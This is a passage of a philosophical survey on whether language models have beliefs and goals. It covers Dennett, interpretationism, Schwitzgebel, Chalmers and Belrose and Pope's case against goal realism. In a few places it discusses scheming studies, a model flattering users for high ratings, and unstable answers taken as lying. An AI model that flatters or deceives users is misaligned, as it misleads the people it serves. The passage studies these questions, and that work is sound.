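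Edited facts also behave less like beliefs than the first demonstrations suggested. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether an edit carries over to related facts, and a test called QAEdit, in which edits that worked on the original prompt became less reliable when researchers asked natural questions, let the model answer freely or made many edits in a row. Chalmers notes that models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so some edits may change what a model does with a word without changing what it believes about the thing the word refers to.

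People don't draw every consequence of what they believe either. Ramsey and colleagues allow that Henry could believe his keys are in the refrigerator and go on searching the bedroom. But if an edit affects hardly any related answers, it is better to say that the researchers changed an answer than a belief.

These results weaken the case against beliefs, because they show that researchers can change a single fact in a large network that stores many facts in its weights. They weaken the case against goals much less, because the edits concern facts such as where a tower is.

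### "It only predicts the next word"

Another argument, which doesn't depend on how networks store information, is that beliefs and goals seem to add nothing to an explanation of a model's output. Engineers can already explain the output, since the model multiplies grids of numbers and its developers trained it to predict the next token.

*Deflating Deflationism*, by Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, distinguishes a weaker form of this argument from a stronger one. In the weaker form, we don't need to attribute mental states to the model because something else explains its behaviour. In the stronger form, the way the model works or came about rules out mental states.

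The weaker argument succeeds only if next-token prediction and mental states are competing explanations of the output, and next-token prediction is the better one. Often they don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain someone's behaviour in terms of neurons without showing that the person has no beliefs. Similarly, finishing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a word-prediction task and a logic task. The next-token explanation is also uninformative because it would fit any output, whereas someone who thinks the assistant believes the flight leaves at nine can predict what it will say about setting an alarm.

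The argument is much better when applied to what models say about themselves. Shevlin (2026) points out in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that a model trained on human writing will claim to have feelings and wishes whether or not it has any. Here the two explanations, training and real mental states, do compete, because they differ on what caused the behaviour. For example, when Anthropic had a Claude model run a vending machine in its offices, the model said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. So the taxi assistant's statement "I want you to catch your flight" is weak evidence that it wants anything. The booking is better evidence, because it depended on a departure time that wasn't in the training text.

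Critics also doubt that models have beliefs because models fail some tasks after small changes in wording. Grzankowski and his co-authors reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive tokens instead of letters. People who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. This is a good reply to isolated failures, but widespread failures would count against a belief. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues more narrowly that studies of scheming often describe models in mental terms that the studies' findings don't justify.

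### "It only plays a role"

In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, so that users can apply everyday psychology to the character without assuming that the system has human-like mental states. Shanahan's position is milder than a denial that models have minds, though he is often read that way. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" is his shorthand for saying that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. He also distinguishes the chatbot that people talk to from the bare model, which only turns tokens into probabilities and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He thinks it is misleading to speak of the bare model's beliefs.

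Shevlin considers a stronger view, on which the character is all there is and the model has no mental states. But ordinary role-play requires a player who has mental states. An actor playing a furious king is not furious, though he does intend to look furious. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes Roberta playing a queen in a game with Callum. Callum can predict what the queen will do from the queen's beliefs and desires. He can predict it equally well from Roberta's beliefs about the queen and desire to keep up the pretence, so he doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind.

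If the taxi assistant is a character in this sense, something else must have beliefs about the character and aim to portray it. The beliefs and goals would then belong to the network instead of the assistant, and researchers can look for them there by experimenting on role-playing models. Someone who rejects both has to say that nothing is playing the character, and then has to explain the behaviour in some other way.

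### Meaning and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend an argument of the stronger kind in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't have them. If they are right, the assistant's sentence "the flight leaves at nine" is neither true nor false, and it can't be a lie.

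Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. So her intention helps to fix what "bat" meant, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean the sports equipment. They extend the point to all words, because any word could have had a different meaning, and a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. The intention can be implicit, and it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

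Some who reject both beliefs and goals in models think that models lack even implicit intentions. A model represents "bat" by the same number whether the word means the animal or the sports equipment, and the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans without any sign of what its numbers stand for. They say that any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical relations between tokens, and that if it intends anything, it intends to predict a token.

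The point about "bat" is weak, because the word has the same code for both meanings only when it enters the network. Later layers adjust its activations to fit the surrounding words, so "bat" in a text about caves has a different pattern from "bat" in a text about cricket. If the pattern for the animal leads the model to produce the word, the model has something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call an implicit intention. Whether it qualifies depends on what the pattern represents, which we can't learn from a description of the training method.

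Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject the first premise, or at least any demanding version of it. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel proved. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who used it for him, and models get their words from text with the same kind of history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker must also intend to keep the name's existing reference. In an example from Saul Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor when he uses it.

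Even if a model's outputs are meaningless, the model could still have beliefs, just as a dog can believe there is food in its bowl without saying anything. The argument that the outputs are meaningless also gives no independent reason to reject goals, because it assumes that the model has no intentions.

### Treating beliefs and goals as a fiction

A fictionalist can accept any of these arguments and still say that the model wants the user to catch her flight. Fintan Mallory developed a view of this kind in 2023. According to *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Mallory holds that people who talk to a chatbot treat it as a fictional character that can make assertions. He borrows Kendall Walton's idea that make-believe uses props. Children who pretend the living-room furniture is a ship care about the story, but in what Walton calls prop-oriented make-believe, people pretend in order to learn about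 the prop. Mallory thinks that pretending a chatbot is a speaker can teach users about its inner workings.

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) suggests that this doesn't quite fit, because users read the output as a claim about the world. Someone who asks a chatbot when her flight leaves wants to know the actual departure time. *Chatting with Bots* objects that, on Mallory's view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a more effective prop. A fictionalist could accept this, since she thinks neither has a mind, but she then has to explain why the chatbot is so much more effective.

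Her main difficulty is that the fiction predicts what models do, and by the reasoning of the no-miracles argument its success needs an explanation. Readers can predict a character in a novel because the author had beliefs about how such a person would act. The people who wrote a model's training text might play the author's part. Shevlin compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result often makes sense although nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison fits early base models, which drifted from one voice to another. It works less well for an assistant that keeps to one task and takes in new information, such as a user's flight time, that none of the people who wrote the training text knew.

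So something in the network must combine the departure time with the request and produce the booking. A fictionalist can say that this mechanism involves no beliefs or goals but usually gives the same results as if it did. The ideal gas law is accurate despite its false assumptions because, in ordinary conditions, the size and interactions of molecules make little difference. A fictionalist must similarly explain which facts about the network make the fiction of beliefs and goals accurate, and where it should fail. She should expect failures like that of an edited model that says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but can't name the tower when asked about Rome.

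However, giving this account may turn the fictionalist into a reductionist. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) illustrates the difference between fictionalism and reductionism with a robot called NAO. A reductionist who says "NAO believes that this is an apple" means that some non-mental fact about the robot makes this a reasonable thing to say. Someone playing with a child can call a marble the mother of a toy block without meaning that anything about the marble makes this reasonable. The fictionalist about AI models needs the facts about the network to matter, because otherwise her predictions would succeed only by luck. And if she finds states that meet Fodor's three conditions, she has found what he would call beliefs and desires.

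The pretence may also be hard to keep up. Shevlin notes that companies often design companion apps such as Replika to make users stop treating the relationship as a game.

### What would a model want from a conversation?

Frankish (2024) runs into the same difficulty with desires alone in *What are large language models doing?* He assumes that to have a belief is to respond as a believer would in a wide range of situations, whatever is going on inside. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it said Berdychiv, in Ukraine (on another trial it said Paris). After answering Berdychiv, it told him that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that the bride was in Berdychiv too, and that anyone wanting to see where he was married should go there. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these answers only by supposing that the model believed Balzac was married in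 Berdychiv. Treating the model as trying to predict the next word would not have helped, because one would have needed to know in detail which sequences of words it expected.

But nobody speaks because of a belief alone. People answer questions because they want to inform or help someone, so predicting the model's answers seems to require attributing such a desire to it. Frankish finds this implausible, because people's desire to communicate comes from being social creatures who need one another to survive, and a model has no needs.

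Frankish's solution is that a model has a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text and must give a reply that is cooperative by human standards, which means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, ChatGPT said "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play and believed this was a good move, much as a chess computer wants to play chess. He calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs and almost no desires.

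Frankish applies his standard unevenly. A chess computer has no needs either, but he still says it wants to play chess, because attributing that desire helps predict its moves. If helping with prediction can justify attributing a desire, a lack of needs can't rule out a desire to inform people.

Frankish has a better argument. Supposing that a model is just playing the chat game predicts its text as well as attributing any richer set of desires to it would. He says that people deserve a richer description because what they say fits with what they do outside the conversation. But the taxi assistant also acts outside the conversation when it books a taxi. By Frankish's own standard, the assistant wants the user to catch her flight if attributing that desire to it predicts bookings that the chat game description doesn't.

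## Beliefs and goals as patterns in behaviour

Frankish's standard for belief, which is to respond as a believer would whatever happens inside, belongs to a family of views about minds in general. On these views, beliefs and desires are patterns in what someone does and would do. People really have them, and models may too, but nobody should expect to find them by searching a brain or a network. If these views are right, beliefs don't have to be stored separately, so it matters little that Ramsey and colleagues' network stored sixteen sentences in the same 73 numbers.

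### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given the information it has had, and what it ought to want, given its situation, and then expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

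Suppose the airline writes to the user that her nine o'clock flight now leaves at eleven. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the taxi assistant expects it to move the taxi from seven to nine and tell the user about the change. They can predict this in seconds without knowing any of the model's weights. Dennett held that something is a believer in the full sense if people can predict its behaviour this way reliably and across many situations.

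Critics took this for instrumentalism. Dennett's answer was that the predictions succeed because there is something in the behaviour for them to pick up.

### Real patterns

Dennett (1991) proposed a test from information theory in *Real Patterns*. A pattern exists in some data if the data has a description shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

Suppose a log lists 1,000 taxi bookings, each with one of 16 possible pickup times. Recording each time takes 4 bits (a bit is one yes-or-no answer, and 2⁴ = 16), so the full list takes 4,000 bits. Someone who also has the passengers' tickets notices that the pickup is nearly always two hours before departure. Suppose stating this rule takes 100 bits, and 50 bookings break it. For each exception, she needs 10 bits to give its place in the log and 4 to give the actual time. The exceptions therefore take 50 × 14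 = 700 bits, and her whole description takes 800, a fifth of the full list. If she doesn't mind being wrong about one booking in twenty, she can leave out the exceptions and use only the 100 bits that state the rule.

If the assistant had picked times at random, the rule would be right about once in 16 bookings. Listing the exceptions would then take over 13,000 bits, and the rule would describe no pattern.

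Dennett illustrates the use of such patterns with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. A glider is an arrangement of five live cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. A computer predicting a 200-by-200 grid 400 steps ahead cell by cell must make 16 million updates. Someone who recognises a lone glider can tell at once that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal, unless it hits something. The rules are only about cells, but it would be odd to deny that gliders exist. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the same way.

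### Which interpretation explains the behaviour best?

Passing this test does not settle which beliefs to attribute. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by three criteria taken together:

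1. Accuracy: its predictions are mostly right.
2. Power: it makes predictions in many circumstances that one can specify independently.
3. Tractability: the predictions are easy to work out.

Saying that an apple wants to reach the ground is easy but doesn't help predict when it will fall, because nobody can tell when the apple wants to fall except by watching it. By contrast, knowing that a person likes coffee helps predict that she will turn down a fourth cup and buy another tomorrow. Attributing beliefs and goals to the chatbot ELIZA fails even if the program fools someone for an hour, because treating it as a table of canned replies predicts its mistakes better.

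For language models, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a prompt that introduces Lu, a professor of French history. The model may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. As in Frankish's Balzac example, the easiest way to predict these answers is to attribute a belief to the model. This can work even when the model is wrong. If it invents the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, one can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If it puts the office in Chicago instead, that counts against the attribution, and after enough such answers an interpretationist would drop it.

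Lederman and Mahowald also give a separate argument that language models can have intentions. Some researchers compare the models to libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written and have no attitudes of their own. This comparison fits Mandelkern and Linzen's point that models get names from people who already used them. But when Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts, it described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although the training text did not use it for him. People introduce names by intending them to refer to someone, so a simple explanation is that GPT-4 intended this name to refer to Robespierre.

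The intention might instead belong to the developers, the user or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald find the reader the most promising of these, but if meaning depends on readers, it is hard to explain why words formed in sand by chance by the wind mean nothing. They are also somewhat sympathetic to the view that the new name refers to no one. The case of Lu seems to be the better evidence, because the description would lead a reader to Robespierre whatever name accompanied it.

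Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took up desires in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. For an interpretationist, the answer is whichever hypothesis about its desires explains its behaviour best. The criteria give different verdicts on four hypotheses about the taxi assistant:

| The assistant wants to | What the hypothesis explains well | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the likeliest next token | It covers every output. | It is hard to use, because one must already know which text is likely. |
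| Play Frankish's chat game | It predicts cooperative answers in any conversation. | It predicts little about actions outside the conversation, such as bookings. |
| Get high ratings | It predicts flattery as well as help. | It predicts little where the model has no sign that anyone will rate the result. |
| Help the user | It predicts both answers and bookings. | It fails if the model flatters the user at her expense. |

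The last two hypotheses predict different responses when the user insists that she needs only twenty minutes at the airport. A model that wants to help her will object, and one that wants a high rating is more likely to agree. Interpretationists can test this without looking inside the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless find the evidence about models' dispositions to act inconclusive. They think representationalists have the easier task, because people have less behavioural evidence about models than about one another but can inspect all of a model's internals.

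### Belief as something like a personality trait

Eric Schwitzgebel's theory of belief doesn't require an interpreter. According to his paper *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, facts about belief consist entirely of facts near the surface. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, and nobody would stop calling a talkative friend an extravert on learning that the friend had an unusual brain. In the same way, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to call them hideous, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste if she wears them, and so on. The pattern allows for exceptions, since someone with this belief might still wear them to put off a suitor.

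Schwitzgebel's surface includes behaviour as well as dispositions to draw conclusions and to have conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of plaid. It leaves out brain states and the details of how a mind processes information.

To defend this, he imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who have all the same dispositions but very different inner workings. If people kept "believes" for Trina and coined "schmelieves" for Jordan, they would soon need a third word for what the two have in common, because that is what they need to know when, for example, buying either friend a birthday present. People would then use the third word as they use "believes" now.

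Safety researchers worry about what a model would do in situations that nobody has tried. A model's dispositions include how it would behave in those situations, and looking inside the model can help show this. The inside of a model can therefore be good evidence about its beliefs, even if its beliefs don't consist of anything inside it.

Consciousness makes the theory hard to apply to AI. If belief requires certain experiences, people who disagree about whether a model has experiences will also disagree about whether it believes anything. Schwitzgebel therefore introduces "belief*", which keeps the behavioural part of the pattern and drops the conscious part. A language model believes* that a flight leaves at nine if, roughly:

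1. it consistently gives that time when someone asks;
2. it often mentions or relies on that time when it bears on something else;
3. it rarely contradicts it, contradicts what obviously follows from it, or claims not to know;
4. it combines it with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter for its answers;
5. these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence comes in.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that models did well on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but did not meet the conditions in general. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. Today's models are much stronger, so the example is now more useful for showing how the test works than for showing what models can do.

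He expects people to find talk of belief hardest to avoid with robots. If someone moves a patient's pills while a nursing robot is away, and the robot comes back and goes to the old drawer, people will naturally explain this by saying the robot believes the pills are still there. Speakers will not bother to pronounce the asterisk, and "belief" may eventually mean belief*.

Krzysztof Posłajko accepts much of this picture in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024) but calls his version antirealism. Schwitzgebel says they disagree mainly about what people ordinarily mean by "belief". Posłajko thinks people take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause behaviour. On his view, if no such states form a robust natural kind, the ordinary concept is misleading and needs revision, although beliefs still exist and statements about them can be true. Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary concept requires only the surface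 pattern.

Schwitzgebel replies that everyday thinking contains both ideas and that philosophers can refine it to favour either one. He suspects that they then differ mostly over the importance of consciousness and how much respect to give everyday categories that don't match scientific ones. "Fish" is such a category, since a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout, yet fish seem real enough. Posłajko's antirealism is mild. He rejects a popular account of what beliefs are, much as someone could reject a popular account of what light is without denying that light exists.

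### Quasi-beliefs

One can also describe the pattern without saying whether it amounts to belief. Chalmers does this in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* with the notion of a quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes that the flight leaves at nine if, on an appropriate scheme of interpretation, one can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Quasi-desires work the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself like this. Chalmers notes that most philosophers reject interpretationism as a theory of belief, and he offers his definition only as a stipulation about what "quasi-belief" means.

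Two engineers who disagree about machine minds can then agree about what the assistant quasi-believes and make the same prediction about the taxi. Quasi-belief is more neutral than Schwitzgebel's belief*. Both leave open whether the model is conscious, but quasi-belief also leaves open whether the right behaviour would be enough for belief even in a conscious being.

A drawback is that even very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, which Chalmers himself calls "cheap". A Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cross it. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that ELIZA could likewise count as quasi-desiring to know more about its user, although talking to a language model seems different in kind from talking to ELIZA. Chalmers could exclude ELIZA by adding Lederman and Mahowald's requirement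 that the interpretation do better than simpler explanations, but the Roomba would probably still qualify.

Congdon also thinks the real question has only been postponed, and for some purposes that is true. Suppose the assistant tells the user that the flight is at nine, while everything else it does fits a flight at six. It has quasi-lied, but someone still has to decide whether a quasi-lie deserves the same response as a lie.

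Congdon also objects that one prompt telling a model to play a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs, which suggests that they are predictions about a context and not psychological states. He prefers to describe models as predicting and steering, terms he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An interpreter can reply that the model may have changed its quasi-desires but kept its quasi-beliefs, like an actor starting a new part. She can check by asking the model to drop the role and seeing whether its earlier answers return.

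Chalmers attaches quasi-beliefs to a particular conversation. Different machines may handle successive steps, and the company may switch models halfway, but each step receives the conversation history from the previous one. He calls this series of steps a thread and thinks it is what users talk to. Jonathan Birch draws the opposite conclusion from similar facts. According to Keeling and Street (2026), he holds that the characters people meet in chatbots are projections in the user's mind, because processing spread over several models leaves no single, continuous thing that could have the character's beliefs. For an interpretationist, it is enough that one set of attitudes explains the whole thread.

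### When several interpretations fit

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "attached part of a rabbit", and either meaning will fit everything the speakers do if the linguist adjusts the rest of her translation to match. Similarly, in the umbrella example, different combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour.

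*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises an objection to thought logging. If several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there is no unique log to recover, and a researcher's log will depend partly on choices she made beforehand. The abstract concludes that one must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints.

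Dennett's test faces a similar difficulty because, as McAllister observes, empirical data contain many patterns. In the log of 1,000 bookings, the rule about two hours took 100 bits to state and its 50 exceptions took 700 bits to list. Suppose someone else describes the assistant as wanting users to catch their flights and having beliefs about traffic. Her description takes 380 bits because it includes those beliefs, but it leaves only 30 exceptions, which take 420 bits. Each description totals 800 bits with its exceptions, and both patterns are real by Dennett's test, even though they predict different pickup times when a road closes.

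Dennett accepts that two interpreters can attribute different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that makes one of them right. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This comparison suits only interpretations that make all the same predictions, because equivalent readings on the two scales describe the same temperature.

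Sometimes an interpreter only needs to see more behaviour. Observing the assistant during a few road closures, for example, would decide between the two descriptions of the log. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss the subtler problem of telling belief from acceptance. A person accepts a claim when she relies on it in acting, which she can do without believing it. A cautious traveller might plan for a nine o'clock departure while suspecting that the flight leaves at ten. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what people accept varies with what is at stake. To find out whether the assistant believes a claim or only accepts it, a researcher could keep the ticket the same and change how much it matters if the user is late. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too coarse to tell belief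 from acceptance, and that researchers therefore need to observe models in many different settings.

Observing more behaviour can't settle the umbrella case, because the two descriptions imply the same choice in every possible situation. Chalmers notes that theories which base a state's content on how the system uses it often leave more than one interpretation open, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information, meaning what the state correlates with under the right conditions. An inner state that rose and fell with the weather forecast would be evidence of how likely the agent thinks rain is.

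Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and proposes a stricter account. On his criterion, a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can faithfully translate the system into the pattern. This would rule out contrived interpretations that need a long list of special cases. Like Chalmers's suggestion, the criterion can make a system's internal workings relevant to what it believes, which a theory of belief as purely a pattern in behaviour was supposed to avoid.

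### A table with all the right answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would behave as if it had beliefs, but it would only look up each reply. Nobody could build one, because there are too many possible conversations to store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

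By Lederman and Mahowald's criteria, the machine has beliefs, because their answer to ELIZA does not work for it. ELIZA's table is small, and knowing about it helps people predict the program's mistakes. Nobody could predict anything by reading through the machine's 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, whereas attributing beliefs to it would be easy and just as accurate.

Schwitzgebel draws the same consequence from theories that consider only behaviour. Such a theory implies that a figure of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted like someone who believed this. He presumes that this is physically impossible, but the theory has to cover any case we can coherently conceive. His own theory treats a figure with no experiences as at best a borderline believer.

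Interpretationists can reply that people's intuitions about impossible machines are a poor guide to a word they learned from real cases. The objection also has little force against language models. A model has far too few weights to store an answer to every possible conversation, so it must compute most of its answers, and the mechanism that computes them can explain why the pattern continues in new cases.

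### Predicting without causing

A belief that is only a pattern in behaviour might predict what someone does without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm. The belief seems even less able to be a cause than the barometer, because it partly consists of the behaviour it should explain. If believing that the flight leaves at nine is just a disposition to answer "nine" and book the taxi for seven, it is hard to see how the belief could produce the booking. Dennett presents Fodor as demanding a hidden process in which the pattern exists in a pure form, before errors obscure it in behaviour. Dennett replies that people can see the pattern and use it to predict behaviour, whatever process lies behind it.

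Schwitzgebel points out that "because" doesn't always introduce an inner cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, although fragility is only a disposition to break. A curve gets steeper because its equation is exponential, and that explanation involves no causes.

These examples show that beliefs can explain behaviour well even when the explanation doesn't include a mechanism. Safety researchers also want to know where to intervene. A manufacturer has to change a glass's structure to make it less fragile, and developers similarly have to change the network or its inputs to change what a model wants. Someone who thinks of beliefs as patterns can agree with all of this. She would describe the altered activations in the departure-time experiment as a cause of the model's new dispositions, while a representationalist would describe them as the new belief itself.

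### Selective realism, or another idea of what is real?

The pattern view meets all three conditions for realism. Patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, statements about beliefs can be literally true, and people can find out which ones are true. Applied to goals, it is also a form of goal reductionism, since on this view no further fact beneath the pattern makes it a goal. A goal realist, who thinks goals come before behaviour and help to cause it, could accept every prediction a pattern theorist makes and still think the theorist had left out the goal. In *Get Real*, his reply to a collection of critical essays, Dennett (1994) contrasts superficialism with what he calls "hysterical realism".

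The view that beliefs and goals are patterns in behaviour is not selective by itself, because interpreters normally attribute beliefs and desires together. Frankish came close to a selective verdict, but still attributed one desire to the model. *Deflating Deflationism* is selective about mental states but treats beliefs and goals alike. It takes ordinary practice as a defeasible reason to attribute states that make few metaphysical demands, including knowledge, belief and desire, and recommends more caution about states that demand more.

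A pattern theorist who wants to accept beliefs and reject goals could ask whether a goal shortens the description of a model's behaviour. In the log of bookings, adding the goal and the beliefs about traffic lengthened the description by 280 bits, but it also removed 20 exceptions, which shortened it by the same amount. If it had removed only ten, it would have shortened the description by only 140 bits, and the simple rule would have given the shorter description. But the description with the goal would still have taken only 940 bits, far fewer than the 4,000 in the full list, so the goal would still have passed Dennett's test for being real. To reject it, the theorist would need a stricter rule, such as accepting only the posits in the shortest description.

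## Accepting some inner states of AI models and not others

Several writers on AI already accept some of a model's inner states and not others, though few call themselves selective realists. Some accept representations and leave goals undecided, while others reject goals. Still others accept beliefs and goals but attribute them to the character a model plays, or to the conversation, rather than to the network. Any of these positions is coherent if its holder states in advance a rule for which states to accept, applies it consistently, can identify the accepted states without relying on the rejected ones, explains in another way what the rejected states were used to explain, and says what talk about them still means.

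### Representations without a verdict on goals

Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions that philosophers have placed on representation in people and animals, and argue that language models meet all five:

1. The state carries information about the world.
2. The state affects what the system does.
3. Reasoning that uses the state follows the patterns of everyday psychology.
4. Relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
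5. A process of selection, such as evolution, favoured the state because of the information it carries.

Probes provide evidence for the first condition, and interventions provide evidence for the second. For the fourth, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 how some shades of red correspond to numerical colour codes, and the model could then match codes to shades of blue. For the fifth, they treat training as the counterpart of evolution. Mutations are random and training adjustments are not, but they think either process gives a standard for when a state is working normally.

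Selective realists are more cautious about beliefs and desires than about representations. A wall map of an airport represents the gates but has no beliefs or desires. On nearly every theory, a system with beliefs and desires must also have dispositions to act, and these must be stable enough that the best explanation of its behavior is that it is pursuing a goal.

One reason to doubt that a bare model has desires is that it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text might still have desires. They also cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which GPT-4 played a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other responds. GPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder if it had earlier been the proposer. This is modest evidence of planning, because the earlier round could have influenced the later answer in many ways. Coding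 agents are better evidence, because they divide a large task into parts, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails.

A user's prompt usually sets the agent's goal, and the agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe begin each session with no memory of the last. These are weak reasons to doubt that the agents want anything, since an employee can want to finish a job that her manager gave her, and a person with amnesia can want lunch. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that posttraining gives models only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. An agent's apparent goals might then be a mix of tendencies from pretraining, posttraining and instructions, with no clear order of priority. This is a stronger objection, because if two of these influences conflict and nothing in the model determines which takes priority, there may be no fact about what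 the agent wants.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat may be instability, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The model would then be saying different things to different people without believing them, and its unstable answers would be evidence of lying. But since almost any answer would please somebody, the second reply explains a model's behaviour only if one can say beforehand what would please the particular user.

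Goldstein and Levinstein's position mostly satisfies the conditions for coherence. The difficulty is their third condition on representation, which comes from Fodor. Everyday psychology explains actions by beliefs and desires together, so if a state had to combine with desires in the usual way to count as a representation, nobody could accept representations and leave desires open. They avoid this problem by looking only at how models reason about the world, for example in working out the state of a board game. But they also ask whether a state that guides behaviour under one prompt and not another could be a belief, so this instability leaves open whether models have beliefs as well as whether they have goals.

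### The case against goal realism

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the blog AI Optimists, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject goal realism, the view that a system's goals come before its behaviour and explain it. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many heuristics, each active in certain contexts, and that people may find it convenient to sum up the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. The taxi assistant might have one heuristic for reading tickets, another for booking two hours ahead and another for replacing a taxi that cancels. Saying that the assistant wants her to catch her flight would summarise these heuristics without naming a further cause.

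Belrose and Pope think it would be too inefficient for an AI to have a goal separate from the engine that pursues it. Some writers picture AIs this way, with a "goal slot" whose contents could be changed to redirect all of the AI's abilities at once. Beren Millidge, whom Belrose and Pope quote, points out that such an engine would have to store information that might matter for any possible goal, and could not take shortcuts that suit only one. For example, an assistant that only takes people to airports can learn to book two hours ahead, but an engine that was ready for any goal would also need information on how to make a passenger late.

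This is a good reason not to expect a perfectly separate goal. It is weaker for general assistants, because their users ask for thousands of different things, and learning separate shortcuts for each would also be inefficient. Belrose and Pope add that engineers generally do better by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from separately trained parts. But a network trained as a whole can still develop distinct parts, just as animals evolved hearts and livers even though evolution selects whole animals.

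Even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that asks a language model for a number of surgical plans, has a classifier estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. To see what it would do, suppose that the language model writes three kinds of plan:

| Plan | Share of the plans written | Estimated chance of a lawsuit |
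|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 90% | 2% |
| Unusually careful operation | 9.99% | 1% |
| Keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate | 0.01% | 0.1% |

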